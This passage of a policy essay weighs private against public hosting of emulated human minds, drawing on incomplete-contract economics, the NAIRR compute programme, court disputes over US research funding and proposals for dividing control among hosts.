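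A host that wants new customers has some reason to behave well, because families would hear about price rises and long outages, though they would be much less likely to hear about deleted connections. Forced labour would become profitable only if running costs fell a long way, and by then there might be more hosts to choose from.

### Why a private owner cuts too much

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a company. The model starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. A government can specify how many meals prisoners get each day, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may use force. Whoever owns the prison decides the matters that the contract doesn't cover.

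In the model, one manager runs the prison and can look for ways to cut costs, which also lower quality, or for ways to raise quality. He and the government can both see the results, but neither could prove them to a court, so the contract can't cover them.

A manager who owns the prison can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps all the savings, and the public bears the loss of quality. If he thinks of an improvement, the government has to agree to pay extra for it, and in the model they split the gain equally. A salaried public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. He gets a share of any saving only after the harm is subtracted, and the share is small because the government could carry out much of his idea with a different manager.

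Let *e* be the effort the manager spends on cutting costs and *i* the effort he spends on quality. His cost-cutting saves *c(e)* and does harm worth *b(e)*, while his improvements are worth *β(i)* net of their costs. A prime marks the extra amount from a little more effort, so *c′(e)* is the extra saving. The share of the gains that the government couldn't get without this particular manager is *λ*, between 0 and 1. Each unit of effort costs him one unit, and he stops when another unit would bring him less than that.

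| | Effort on cutting costs stops when | Effort on quality stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c′(e) − b′(e)* = 1 | *β′(i)* = 1 |
| Private owner | *c′(e)* = 1 | ½ *β′(i)* = 1 |
| Public manager | ½ *λ* (*c′(e) − b′(e)*) = 1 | ½ *λ β′(i)* = 1 |

The private owner doesn't account for the harm when he cuts costs, so he cuts too much. He also does too little to improve quality, because he gets only half of the benefit. The public manager does too little both to cut costs and to improve quality.

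Suppose, using invented figures, that somebody running a host could develop a technique that saves $30 million but does $28 million of harm to residents, and an improvement worth $12 million. Each takes $4 million of effort. A private owner would develop both, since he keeps all of the $30 million and half of the $12 million. A public manager with a *λ* of one half would get a quarter of each net gain, or $0.5 million and $3 million, so he would develop neither. Counting everybody's gains and losses, the cost-cutting technique loses $2 million and the improvement gains $8 million, so private ownership is better by $6 million. If there had been nothing to improve, public ownership would have been better by $2 million.

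Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is always cheaper in their model, but its quality may be better or worse. Public provision is clearly better when the harm from cutting costs nearly equals the savings and either there is little room for improvement or the public manager is hard to replace.

They thought that prisons came close to this. Private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10 per cent less per prisoner, mainly because they paid their guards less. The prisons' contracts often relied on an accreditation body's 463 standards, which were detailed about calories and the time between meals but vague about the use of force. Officials in Tennessee compared a private prison with two public ones over 15 months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 in the public ones, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The officials still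 rated all three very highly and played down the gap because the prisons might have reported incidents differently.

A detention centre in New Jersey did worse. The company ESMOR won the contract to run it by underbidding a competitor, partly through lower planned wages, and hired former warehouse guards. When the detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

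Hart and colleagues admit that this evidence is thin. They found no large study of quality, and one survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico favoured the private prison. The model is more reliable for explaining what private owners are tempted to do than for estimating how often they do it.

### How far hosting resembles a prison

The table compares hosting with the conditions under which public provision does better in the model.

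| Condition | Does hosting meet it? |
|---|---|
| The contract can't specify everything that matters | Yes. It can promise speed and running time, but nobody can yet define a faithful emulation precisely enough for a court |
| Cutting costs does a lot of harm | Very likely, since some savings would come out of the resident's own brain |
| There is little to gain from improving quality | No. Early hosting would be crude, and residents would benefit greatly from improvements |
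| Or the public manager is hard to replace | Perhaps, if only a few dozen engineers understand the software |
| Staff can't make changes without the owner's approval | Only if the owner can see what they do |
| The government cares about harm to the people it serves | Unknown |

Hosting therefore meets the conditions less neatly than prisons do. The best reason to expect good work from a public host is that its chief engineer would be hard to replace, but that would also make it hard to dismiss him for abusing a resident.

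Hart and colleagues set aside cases in which cost-cutting does more harm than it saves, though they say such cases are easy to analyse. Hosting could well produce them. Suppose the technique in the example did $45 million of harm instead of $28 million. A government that found out could pay the host not to use it, and any payment between $30 million and $45 million would leave both better off, so the host would profit from devising a harmful technique and threatening to use it.

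Hart and colleagues have a similar worry about private armies. A company that owned a country's nuclear weapons might withhold them in an emergency until the government paid. Generals can also turn on their government, but the government can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects him, whereas it could not remove the company until the company had clearly broken its contract. A hosting company could likewise threaten to pause five emulated people the week before its contract came up for renewal. This is a better argument for public ownership than the cost-cutting argument, because it applies even if the company's engineers are excellent.

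The claim about public motives depends on the last condition in the table. The public manager in the model leaves harmful savings alone only because the government subtracts the harm before giving him his share. If a government regards residents as software and counts the harm as zero, it treats the whole $30 million saving as a gain. The manager's quarter is then $7.5 million, which exceeds the $4 million cost of his effort, so he develops the technique and the government approves it. A public host therefore has less reason than a company to exploit its residents only if someone in government gives weight to their interests.

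### Protection agencies

Chomanski's rival proposal doesn't need a caring government. He assumes that emulations could earn an income from valuable work. They would spend some of it on protection from people who might harm them, so entrepreneurs would set up agencies to sell that protection. He leaves the details open, but an agency might keep a resident's backups, inspect the host and sue it. Residents unhappy with their agency would switch to another.

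Competition would lower the agencies' prices and also encourage them to look for neglect, since a neglected resident is a potential customer for every other agency. A public inspector lacks this incentive because their salary is the same whether or not they overlook abuse. Chomanski even expects the agencies to search for laboratories that create emulations in secret, perhaps by monitoring energy use.

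Agencies should also be harder to capture than a government office. Chomanski quotes the philosopher Christopher Freiman, who argues that if parents needed a licence to have children, politics would often outweigh the evidence in deciding who got one. Chomanski expects the same of licences to create emulations, especially if there is money or prestige in creating them. A company could corrupt a licensing system by winning over one office, but to corrupt a market in protection it would have to win over every agency, including any new one founded because the old ones had become useless.

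A host could still refuse to let any agency inspect its machines, so the scheme works only if residents can choose a host that allows inspection. Agencies might also merge, or secretly take money from the hosts they inspect. Competition law already deals with problems like these, though not always well.

The assumption about income is a bigger problem. An emulated barrister who charged $1,000 an hour and worked at five times natural speed would earn $5,000 per hour of real time, but running her for that hour would cost $40,000 on the central estimate. At that rate, $1 billion would last less than three years. She would have nothing left to spend on protection, so someone else would have to pay for it, and the agency would have to please that person instead of her. If she fell out with whoever paid, she would be in the same position as Nathan.

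The assumption looks more plausible if hardware becomes cheap. Scientific American summarises Hanson's scenario, in which emulations run faster than biological people, copy themselves repeatedly and dominate the world economy. Together they would have plenty of money, though an individual might not. If employers can copy any willing worker, pay for ordinary work will fall towards the cost of running one more copy, and a worker who earns just enough to keep running can't afford an agency either.

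Another of Chomanski's ideas would suit a resident with no income better, although he offers it for emulated animals, which can't hire anyone. Outsiders could sue on the animal's behalf and keep part of the damages. He notes that this might give them a reason to hope for abuse, and suggests that companies selling liability insurance to the creators might help limit that temptation. The outsiders would also need evidence from inside the host's machines.

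Governments could also give each resident a voucher for protection and let the resident pick the agency. Hart and colleagues think the case for private schools is very strong under a voucher system, because parents can judge a school and move their child. They are more cautious about hospitals, where patients often can't tell whether the hospital has skimped on their care. Residents are more like patients, though an agency with good engineers could do some of the judging for them. This would keep most of what is attractive in Chomanski's scheme but fund it with public money.

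### What a public place is worth to people who never take it

A public host can help people who never live on it, because a private host has to treat its residents well enough to keep them. Suppose, for illustration, that staying with a private host is worth 100 to a resident and not running at all is worth nothing. If the resident has nowhere else to go, the host can take up to 100 from them in higher fees, unpaid work or worse conditions before they would rather stop running.

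Now suppose a public host offers a place worth 60, perhaps because it is slower and has poor scenery. The private host can then take only 40, because if it took 41, the resident would be left with 59 and would move.

This depends on whether an applicant can get a public place. If the public host accepts one applicant in ten, the prospect of a place is worth a tenth of 60, or 6, so the private host can take 94. The table shows the most a private host could take in other cases.

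| Chance of a public place | If the place is worth 60 | If the place is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One in ten | 94 | 91 |
| One in two | 70 | 55 |
| Certain | 40 | 10 |

If a government has to choose between improving its public host and enlarging it, enlarging it would usually help residents of private hosts more, because mediocre places for everyone protect residents better than excellent places for half of them.

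The table treats leaving as a gamble, but a sensible resident would apply elsewhere first and leave only after getting an offer. If the host knew who had an offer, it could take only 40 from the one resident in ten who had one, but still 100 from each of the other nine. The average would be 94, the same as in the table, but only the resident with an offer would be protected.

At their present size, public programmes would offer hardly any protection. Nagar and Eaves calculated in 2025 that NAIRR provided about as much computing power as 5,000 H100s, a quarter of what one emulated mind would need on the central estimate.

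A single empty place might still protect residents from being singled out, but it would be almost useless against a general price rise. If a host with a hundred residents raised the price for one resident at a time, each could threaten to move to the empty place. If it raised the price for everybody at once, each resident would have only a one in a hundred chance of getting the place, and the host could take 99.4.

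Nor does it help against anything that the resident never notices, such as secret copying.

### How companies could capture a public host

A publicly owned host can still depend on companies for its chips, staff or computing time. Of these companies, chip suppliers have the least power over individual residents. They can raise prices or refuse to supply spare parts and software updates, but they don't decide which residents run. But a public host that owned its machines would have to replace them about every five years, and because residents would be running on them, it couldn't wait long for prices to fall, as a university buying a computer can. Having two suppliers would help if the host paid for software that ran on both kinds of chip.

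A company hired to run a public data centre has considerable power over it. Hart and colleagues treat the right to run a prison for a number of years as equivalent to owning it for that time, because the operator makes the decisions that the contract leaves open. By the same reasoning, a government that builds a data centre and then hires a company to run it gives that company a private owner's motive for as long as the contract lasts.

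The operator may also weaken its own supervision. The US immigration service had its own officials at the detention centre in New Jersey. According to the service's report, ESMOR told its guards not to share information with these officials. Several months before the riot, ESMOR encouraged the service to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre. Hart and colleagues add that the service didn't do all it could to enforce the contract.

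Politicians might prefer a private operator because it would pay them bribes. In the model, a company that owns the prison has a secure position and can expect half of the gains from running it, so it would pay a bribe of up to that amount to get it. A prospective public warden would pay nothing, because the government could replace him before he signed a contract. If running a host produced gains of $100 million, a corrupt minister could collect up to $50 million by privatising it and nothing by keeping it public.

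Patronage has the opposite effect, because politicians who want the votes of public employees will keep too many services in government hands and hire too many people to run them. Residents might not mind the extra staff, who could make the service better, but taxpayers would pay for them.

A company that donates computing time also gains influence because it can stop donating. If forty people were running on one company's machines for free, the government would hesitate to fine that company or break it up.

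### A warning from 2021 and what followed

AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two American research institutes that study technology's effects on society, made a similar argument against NAIRR in a letter to the task force planning it. They wrote that no institution independent of the large technology companies could provide enough computing power in the short or medium term. The government would have to license it from those companies, so a programme for opening up AI research would strengthen the companies' control of that research. Regulators would then find the companies harder to restrain, and the companies' tools would shape how researchers worked.

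The letter pointed out that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led the national commission that supported the idea, and that executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sat on it. It also cited John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and a supporter of the plan, who had told the magazine Science that building a supercomputer centre would be a huge mistake because it would be out of date within a few years. AI Now Institute and Data & Society urged the task force to drop the shared computers and wanted the money to go to scholarships, research on the social effects of AI, and consultation with the communities that AI harms most.

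The government went ahead, and companies became suppliers, as the letter had predicted. But the letter had expected the government to pay them for access, whereas the pilot relied on donated credits and government supercomputers. The letter's supporters could fairly reply that nobody would have called 5,000 H100s enough compute. In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), an interview from the pilot's first months, Sarah Myers West, who had signed the letter and by then helped to lead AI Now, was still sceptical of the programme's goals.

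Bruch announced that two university centres, rather than a cloud company, will run the National AI Research Resource. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that they will continue the partnership with industry. The lead university also won a second award, for a platform that helps scientists find and share data, and the two awards together are worth nearly $60 million, according to Hoke's *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (2026).

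NSF's newest programme, announced in 2026, follows the same pattern. It provides $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs. Universities, charities, state and local governments and companies will contribute to each hub's computing, while NSF pays for coordination, training and teaching. This lets a fairly small federal budget support a lot of computing, but the agency will have limited influence over the machines. If a cloud company contributed most of a hub's capacity, the other members would struggle to overrule it.

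Nobody seems to have measured whether NAIRR has strengthened the technology companies, but it is too small to have made much difference to them. A public programme that housed a hundred residents could affect them much more. It would need two million H100-equivalents on the central estimate, 400 times what NAIRR had in 2025, and would probably have to get many of them from companies that the letter named.

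## Whether public hosting hands control to the government

Public hosting would move control over residents from companies to officials, and a critic could fairly ask what the residents gain. The critic could argue that officials, like anyone who runs the machines, would be able to delete, copy, alter or isolate a resident, and that they are no more reliably just than a company's managers. The critic could add that a government can restrain a company, but no higher authority can restrain the government.

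No government has hosted an emulated mind, so much of the argument about these claims is reasoning about motives. There is better evidence on whether anyone can restrain a government. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration used research funding and control of a supercomputer against institutions it disliked, and American courts had to decide whether to stop it.

### What a government would want from residents

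Chomanski's doubts about licences and inspections also apply to a public host, since ordinary people would run that too. That is a good reason not to expect officials to be better people than company staff. But they would face different temptations, since a company mostly wants money from its residents, while a government might want silence, information or obedience, some of which would be easy to get.

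Pausing a critic would be the government's cheapest form of control, because it would save the roughly $350 million a year that one resident costs to run on the central estimate. Officials could blame a hardware fault, and the critic could not contradict them while paused. If she had been a journalist, they could also copy her and question the copy about her sources.

Loyal servants would be more valuable and harder to get. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could replace the people whose help a coup needs, letting a very small group,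 or even one person, seize power. Their paper is about AI systems, but many copies of one loyal emulated officer might serve just as well.

Bostrom and Shulman list "coercion by governments to instill loyalty to the existing authorities" among the dangers of digital minds. They also point out that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the most effective attack on every version of it. This method wouldn't require knowing how to edit loyalty into a brain model, which nobody knows how to do. For example, a host could wake a hundred copies of a resident, try a different hour-long argument on each, and use whichever worked best on the original, at a central estimate of about $4 million. A company could do the same to get a resident to sign a contract, but a government has more uses for loyalty.

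Bostrom and Shulman think that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society will have to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. A government that gave resident minds the vote and also controlled their copying could create enough supporters to win elections. It couldn't do so soon, because running 10,000 copies for a single hour on polling day would cost $400 million and take 200 million H100-equivalents, over 300 times what all seven of Europe's planned Gigafactories would have at full size.

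Emulated armies and ballot stuffing would require much cheaper hardware, but a government could silence a critic running on its very first machine. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes for a similar reason that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

### What ownership adds

A government can control people even in a privately owned data centre. It can pass a law requiring hosts to refuse certain customers, obtain a warrant to read a resident's files, or send the police to seize the machines. The objection to public hosting therefore depends on what government ownership adds to these risks.

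Public hosting adds most to the government's control when the state also operates the machines, because officials who only pay a company to run them would need the company's help to copy or question an emulated mind.

A private operator can refuse a government order and tell the public about it. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order and explained its objections in an open letter, and the FBI dropped the matter after finding another way into the phone. A company ordered to copy a resident could respond the same way. If a minister gave that order to the director of a public host, the director could resign or leak it, but an agency can rarely take its own government to court.

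A host that refuses a government order puts its customers at greater risk when they are emulated minds running on its machines. In 2013 Ladar Levison closed Lavabit, his encrypted email service, after a court ordered him to hand over keys that would have exposed his customers' messages. His customers lost their email, but emulated minds would stop running if their host closed on principle.

Many private hosts wouldn't refuse a government order either. A host that earns most of its income from government contracts has a strong reason to comply quietly, and some orders forbid a company to tell its customers. Private hosting therefore gives residents a chance that their host will resist, and that chance is better if there are several hosts that don't all want the same contract.

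Government ownership also makes secrecy easier. Chomanski argues that creating emulations in secret would be a problem under any system, and that it would be hard to hide because it would take so many people and resources. But a government can hide such work better than a company can. It can classify a project and imprison employees who talk about it, and if it owned the data centre, the electricity for a secret copy would appear only on its own bill.

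On the other hand, public ownership brings duties that companies don't have. The free speech and due process guarantees in the US Constitution bind governments but mostly not private firms. A company could decline to renew a resident's contract because it disliked her opinions, but a public agency that did so would probably be breaking the law. Federal agencies must also give reasons for many of their decisions, and courts can overturn those decisions if no reasons are given. These duties only help if somebody enforces them against an unwilling government.

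### Grants, conditions and a supercomputer

The closest recent precedent for hosting is the dispute over Derecho, a supercomputer in Wyoming. NSF planned to transfer its operation from the National Center for Atmospheric Research to the University of Wyoming, as Pampuro reported in *Judge keeps control of supercomputer with Colorado climate lab*.

Colorado Politics' *Federal judge hears request to halt 'stewardship' transfer of NCAR supercomputer* (2026) reports that on 17 December 2025 the White House budget director announced on social media that NSF would break up NCAR. On 12 February an NSF official told NCAR's director that the agency had decided to transfer the supercomputer. When NCAR's leaders asked why at a meeting on 11 March, another official answered, "because NSF has said so." Five days later the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), the group of universities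 that manages NCAR, sued.

In *Research center urges block on transfer of Colorado supercomputer*, Pampuro reports that the government's lawyer argued the judge had nothing to review, because the transfer was still a proposal and NSF had made no final decision. The judge asked how anyone would know when NSF had made one. She pointed to the operating agreement, under which a grants and agreements officer would convey the decision. UCAR's lawyer then pointed to a memo about the transfer on NSF letterhead, signed by a grants and agreements officer.

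On 1 June 2026 Judge R. Brooke Jackson issued a preliminary injunction, which leaves the centre in control of the computer while the case continues. He found that NSF had offered no explanation, had shown "flagrant disregard" for its own procedures, and had never, on the evidence, expressed dissatisfaction with UCAR's management. The headline of Colorado Politics' *Judge blocks federal retaliation against Boulder climate agency* (2026) makes the ruling sound broader than it was, since Jackson wrote only that the decision would be arbitrary if political or personal animus had played any part.

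UCAR had claimed to be collateral damage in a campaign to punish Colorado over mail-in voting and the imprisonment of a former county clerk, Tina Peters. The government instead attributed the decision to the centre's research on human-caused climate change and its diversity policies. Neither explanation was that UCAR had run the computer badly. An emulated resident could likewise lose a good operator over a dispute unrelated to her care.

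UCAR could sue because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers and an agreement to defend. If NSF had run the computer with its own staff, no outside operator could have sued.

In other disputes the administration used funding as leverage. It demanded changes to Harvard's governance and policies, and cut the university's research funding when it refused. The government linked the cuts to Harvard's slowness in dealing with antisemitism. *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026) reports that Judge Allison Burroughs ruled the cuts illegal retaliation and found that the research had little to do with discrimination against Jews. Her ruling restored more than $2.6 billion.

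The government appealed, and in October 2026 its lawyer told the judges that "there's no First Amendment right to money", meaning that the right to free speech doesn't entitle anyone to a grant. He said Harvard's rights came from its contracts and that only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, could decide the case. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) describes the panel as sceptical. A public host could make the same argument about compute. A resident would then have to show that her place was more than a benefit the state had chosen to give her.

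Agencies also ended grants to researchers at the University of California, who sued in June 2025. Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts* reports that the National Institutes of Health and NSF later confirmed in court documents that they had cut grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration". Officials had found the grants by searching for terms such as "diversity" and "health equity". The word "presumed" is worrying, because a keyword search can't show whether an author is for or against something. A host that kept logs of its residents' conversations could search those logs just as easily.

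An appeals court upheld an order blocking the California cuts in May 2026. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on 16 November, and no justice dissented. The government had argued that the order interfered with the executive's priorities for spending taxpayers' money, and would hamper any future administration that wanted to subsidise private projects in line with its policies. This argument has some merit, since elected governments are supposed to choose what to fund. But the freedom to choose which research to support needn't extend to choosing which emulated people go on living.

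### How much the courts could do for a resident

Judges in these disputes did restrain the government, at least for a time. But the people and institutions they protected could survive the wait. Harvard's researchers received termination letters in May 2025 and the ruling came in September. UCAR waited eleven weeks for its injunction, and by then it had lost specialists, including eight at the supercomputing centre. Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center*, raised the possibility that the damage was already done. In August the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, also sued, arguing that the administration had no authority to close the centre (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*).

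A resident whose host had paused her for those eleven weeks couldn't have sued. A relative or an organisation would have had to notice she was gone and have the legal right to act for her. If the host had deleted her and her backups, a judge could have punished those responsible but couldn't have brought her back.

The strength of her case would depend on why the host had paused her. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, grant holders who rely on free speech may be able to go to an ordinary federal court, while those with a contract dispute must go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court mainly awards money, which would be of little use to a paused resident. So a resident paused for her opinions might get a judge to order her restart, while one paused to save money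 might get only compensation for the same loss.

To use the stronger claim, a resident would have to prove the agency's motive. The Legal 500 advises grant holders to keep termination notices, letters and policy directives that might show why an agency acted. A university can keep its own copies, but a resident's would be on the agency's computers unless she had sent them to somebody outside.

The courts haven't all agreed. The Legal 500 notes that a federal appeals panel elsewhere in the country lifted an injunction against the same two presidential orders at issue in the California case. Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*, reports that judges in Chicago seemed doubtful in November about an Illinois nonprofit's challenge to cuts in its education grants. But on 3 December Ferrarin (2026), in *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations*,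 reported that the appeals court in Boston had refused to suspend a judgment that effectively bars the government from ending existing grants solely because of the president's current priorities.

All of these disputes arose in one country under one administration, so they are poor evidence of how often other governments would behave this way. They also involved universities and research centres with expert lawyers, and a government would probably find it easier to win against five residents of a state data centre.

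### Voters and legislators

Citizens can also restrain a government by voting it out. Chomanski describes the republican version of this idea, in which democratic institutions let citizens contest their representatives' decisions and hold officials accountable for how they use their discretion. He leaves open whether this could work for emulations. He doubts that voters would know how residents were faring, and questions whether they would care enough to find out and spend time contesting bad policies.

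He may be too pessimistic about the first residents, who would be few and famous and would have living relatives. Legislators can come to care about a small group of dependent people after meeting one of them. In 1971 Shep Glazer, a kidney patient, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives while connected to a dialysis machine, and the following year Congress agreed to pay for nearly everybody's dialysis. But a resident couldn't travel to Washington as Glazer did, and could reach the committee only over a line that the host controlled. Voters who took an interest might also be more struck by the cost of $350 million a year than by the person it kept running.

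Residents may not have votes. A legislature that regarded them as software would have no reason to enrol them, and one that did enrol them would have to worry that whoever controlled copying could create more voters. Without votes, they would depend on other people's sympathy, as animals do. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out farm animals, as well as rats and mice, the species that researchers use most. Some scholars think officials enforce even its existing provisions too weakly. The Act's exclusions cover the animals whose protection would burden people most. A legislature might similarly pass a generous law for residents but exclude those its security services were using.

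### Private and public hosts under three governments

Whether residents would be safer with a public host depends on what kind of government they have. The table compares three.

| Government | Residents of a private host | Residents of a public host |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-bound: officials give reasons and obey the courts | The host may overcharge them or cut quality, but regulators can restrain it | Officials gain little by exploiting them, and courts can reverse bad decisions |
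| Negligent: officials neither know nor care how residents are | Nobody inspects the host, though it wants to keep customers who pay | Hardware ages, budgets lapse, and officials may pause residents to save money |
| Seized by a faction that ignores the courts | The faction has to find the hosts and force them to obey, and some may resist or send residents abroad | The faction controls the machines, backups and conversation logs from its first day |

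A public host is probably better under a rule-bound government, as long as the government counts residents' interests when it looks for savings. Under a negligent government, residents who can pay would do better with a private host, but hardly anybody can at present prices. Residents who rely on public money would be at risk with either host, because a government that fails to fund its own data centre is unlikely to fund the vouchers.

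A private host is safer if a faction takes over, but perhaps not by much. Sending one resident abroad over a single fast line takes about two days, so a host with a hundred residents would need about six months to send them all. Most coups don't give that much warning. Private hosting would mainly protect residents who already had a recent backup in another country and somebody there willing to run it.

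The weight to give the faction depends on how bad things could get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that not running is worth 0 to a resident and an excellent life is worth 100. A private place is worth 60 and a public one 80 under a rule-bound government, 50 and 40 under a negligent one, and 20 and 0 under a faction. If the chances of these governments are 70, 25 and 5 per cent respectively, a private place is worth 55.5 on average and a public one 66, so a sensible resident chooses the public host.

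But instead of deleting a resident, a faction could keep her running and torment her, or make a thousand copies of her and torment them all. She would much rather not run at all. If that possibility makes a place under the faction worth −200 with a private host and −1,000 with a public one, the averages become 44.5 for the private host and 16 for the public one. With these numbers, the public host loses its advantage once the chance of a faction exceeds about 1.5 per cent. People who disagree about public hosting may therefore agree about how governments usually behave but disagree about how bad an unlikely government could be.

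Nobody can estimate well the chance that a government would misuse its control of a public host. A country that votes every four years would hold ten elections during an emulated mind's forty-year residence, and some of the resulting governments would be very different from the one that built the host. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened at their usual intervals, but on digital rather than biological timescales, a person would have to survive an implausibly large number of them to live a normal lifespan. They conclude that human security would require extremely stable peace and social and economic protections, and emulated residents would presumably need the same. But they also think copying could make bad institutions stable, because a regime could fill its ranks with exact copies of minds committed to enforcing tyranny. A faction that seized a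 country hosting many emulated minds might then be much harder to remove than past dictatorships.

### Power over every machine

Private hosting protects residents from a bad government only if some machines are beyond its reach, and there are good reasons not to allow that. Bostrom and Shulman hold that society "needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware" that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Otherwise, they argue, somebody could create, imprison, copy or murder people inside a computer without anyone outside knowing. If the hardware became cheap enough, this could happen in a private basement.

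This position is in tension with Bostrom and Shulman's warning about governments that instill loyalty. A system that could find every abused resident could also find every critic, and a faction that took power would inherit it. Bostrom and Shulman don't claim to have solved this, but they suggest publishing the source code of any digital inspector so that everyone concerned could check how it works. They also want several parts of society to jointly control autonomous AI police and military forces, with active measures to prevent coups.

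Their position doesn't require public hosting, though. They write that society should be able to govern the hardware, but leave open which institution should do it. An inspector with the right to look inside a machine has less power than an owner, who can switch it off, so someone could consistently want inspectors in every data centre and no government data centres. But anyone who opposes public hosting because they distrust the state should also worry about those inspectors, and keeping inspectors out would leave some private cruelty undiscovered.

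Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation looks comparatively safe if economic property rights in CPU cycles, or computing time, are essentially enforceable. If computing time is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries. Bostrom and Shulman suggest one reason why it might. An invader who massacres a population also destroys its production, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds without damaging the hardware can take over its production.

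Eckersley and Sandberg worry about attackers breaking into computers. A state might defend its machines better than a small company could, but if it kept all its residents at one site, a single break-in could reach all of them. Eckersley and Sandberg also think that open software would make emulation safer if the computers can be kept secure, and perhaps more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open software, which would also let outsiders study the programs that a public host said it was using.

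The argument about property can apply to governments as well as thieves, though this goes beyond the original claim. Users of public compute programmes own none of the time they use. If a resident instead owned forty years of computing time, an official who gave it to somebody else would be taking her property, and could hardly call this declining to renew a grant.

She would still need courts to enforce her title. Many governments can also lawfully take private property for public use if they pay for it, and a fair price would help her only if another host had room for her. A faction that had stopped obeying the courts could take her property without paying.

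## Ways to divide control over public hosts

A government that builds a public host can divide power over its residents, or bind itself in advance not to use that power. There are at least six ways to do this, and most can be combined. Nobody has tried any of them on emulated people, so the evidence comes from computer security, shared resources such as fisheries, and arithmetic.

### Several hosts and a right to move

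Several public bodies could each run a host, in different regions or countries, and the law could let residents move between hosts. A resident whose host slowed her down or cut her off from her friends could then leave. If public money moved with her, hosts would have a reason to treat her well. This arrangement would not stop a host from secretly copying its residents.

The same people must not control all the hosts. EuroHPC JU lets a Gigafactory span several countries only if it has a single governance structure and business model, so sites in Spain and Poland would amount to one host. Its tender also requires data from a site's core activities to stay in the EU. That suits a company with trade secrets, but it would probably stop an emulated mind from moving to Canada.

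Sending a resident's file over a fast line takes two days, and she would keep changing during that time. Data centres can move a running program by copying most of its data while it runs, then stopping it briefly to send whatever has changed. A brain's wiring changes slowly, but the record of each connection's recent activity changes within seconds, so the host would have to pause her to send that record. If the record made up a quarter of the file, the pause would last eleven hours over one line, or about an hour over ten.

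Keeping places free for residents who have to move would cost far more than transferring them. If 100 residents are split equally among five hosts, and any one host might fail, each host needs five empty places so that the other four can take in its twenty residents. On the central estimate, those 25 empty places cost $8.75 billion a year. With only two hosts, each would need fifty empty places, at a total cost of $35 billion a year. In general, *n* equal hosts need spare places equal to 1/(*n* − 1) of the number of residents. Researchers could use the spare machines for work that can be interrupted, such as climate modelling, on condition that they stop when a resident arrives.

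If residents could choose their citizenship, as Chomanski suggests, countries would compete only for those who pay more in tax than they cost. The home country would have to keep paying for everybody else after they left. EU countries already do this for many pensioners, so a German who retires to Spain can use Spanish healthcare at German expense. But a government would be less willing to pay for its critics abroad.

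If a faction seized the national government, regional hosts might hold out for a few days, since the faction would control the army and probably the power grid. Hosts in other countries would hold out much longer. They could protect their existing residents, as well as people who had stored a recent backup with them and left instructions to restart it if nobody heard from them for a week. The faction would control anyone still in the country, along with any copies that domestic hosts had secretly kept of people who left.

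A single hacker could still compromise hosts in different countries at once. Bostrom and Shulman warn that cyberattacks might favour an attacker who strikes many targets through one shared weakness. Residents could move between hosts most easily if every host ran the same software, but then every host would have the same weaknesses. Hosts would be safer if they shared only a file format and each wrote its own software, though a resident might then behave slightly differently after each move.

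### Owning the hardware

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes that each resident would own the hardware she runs on, as a kind of body. At El Capitan's price, a government could buy a resident's share of a machine for about $300 million and sign it over to her.

Owning the chips she runs on would help an emulated person most if the host went bankrupt or wanted them for somebody else. A liquidator could not sell the chips, because they never belonged to the host. If the law also treated the hardware as her body, a technician who switched it off without permission might be charged with assault or worse, whereas a host that breaks a contract usually pays compensation. But ownership would not stop the technician from reading or copying her, because he would still have the passwords.

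A resident who owned her chips would still need somebody else's building, electricity and engineers. She would be rather like an American who owns a mobile home but rents the land under it. Moving such a home costs thousands of dollars, so the landowner can raise the rent and expect most people to stay. The resident's chips would also be nearly worthless after five or ten years, so the law would have to entitle her to replacements.

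A resident would probably be safer without the right to sell her hardware, since if she could sell it or borrow against it, she could lose it to a creditor. Elinor Ostrom discusses the right to sell in her chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009). The political scientist Edella Schlager had found that fishers with the right to manage a coastal fishery could organise themselves, and did better still if they could also keep others out. The right to sell mattered less than earlier writers had claimed, and research on irrigation systems came to a similar conclusion.

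A faction that ignored the courts would also ignore an emulated person's title to her chips, which would be in a building the faction controlled. Ownership would protect her better against a government that was merely negligent, because nobody has to renew it each year, but somebody would still have to pay for her electricity.

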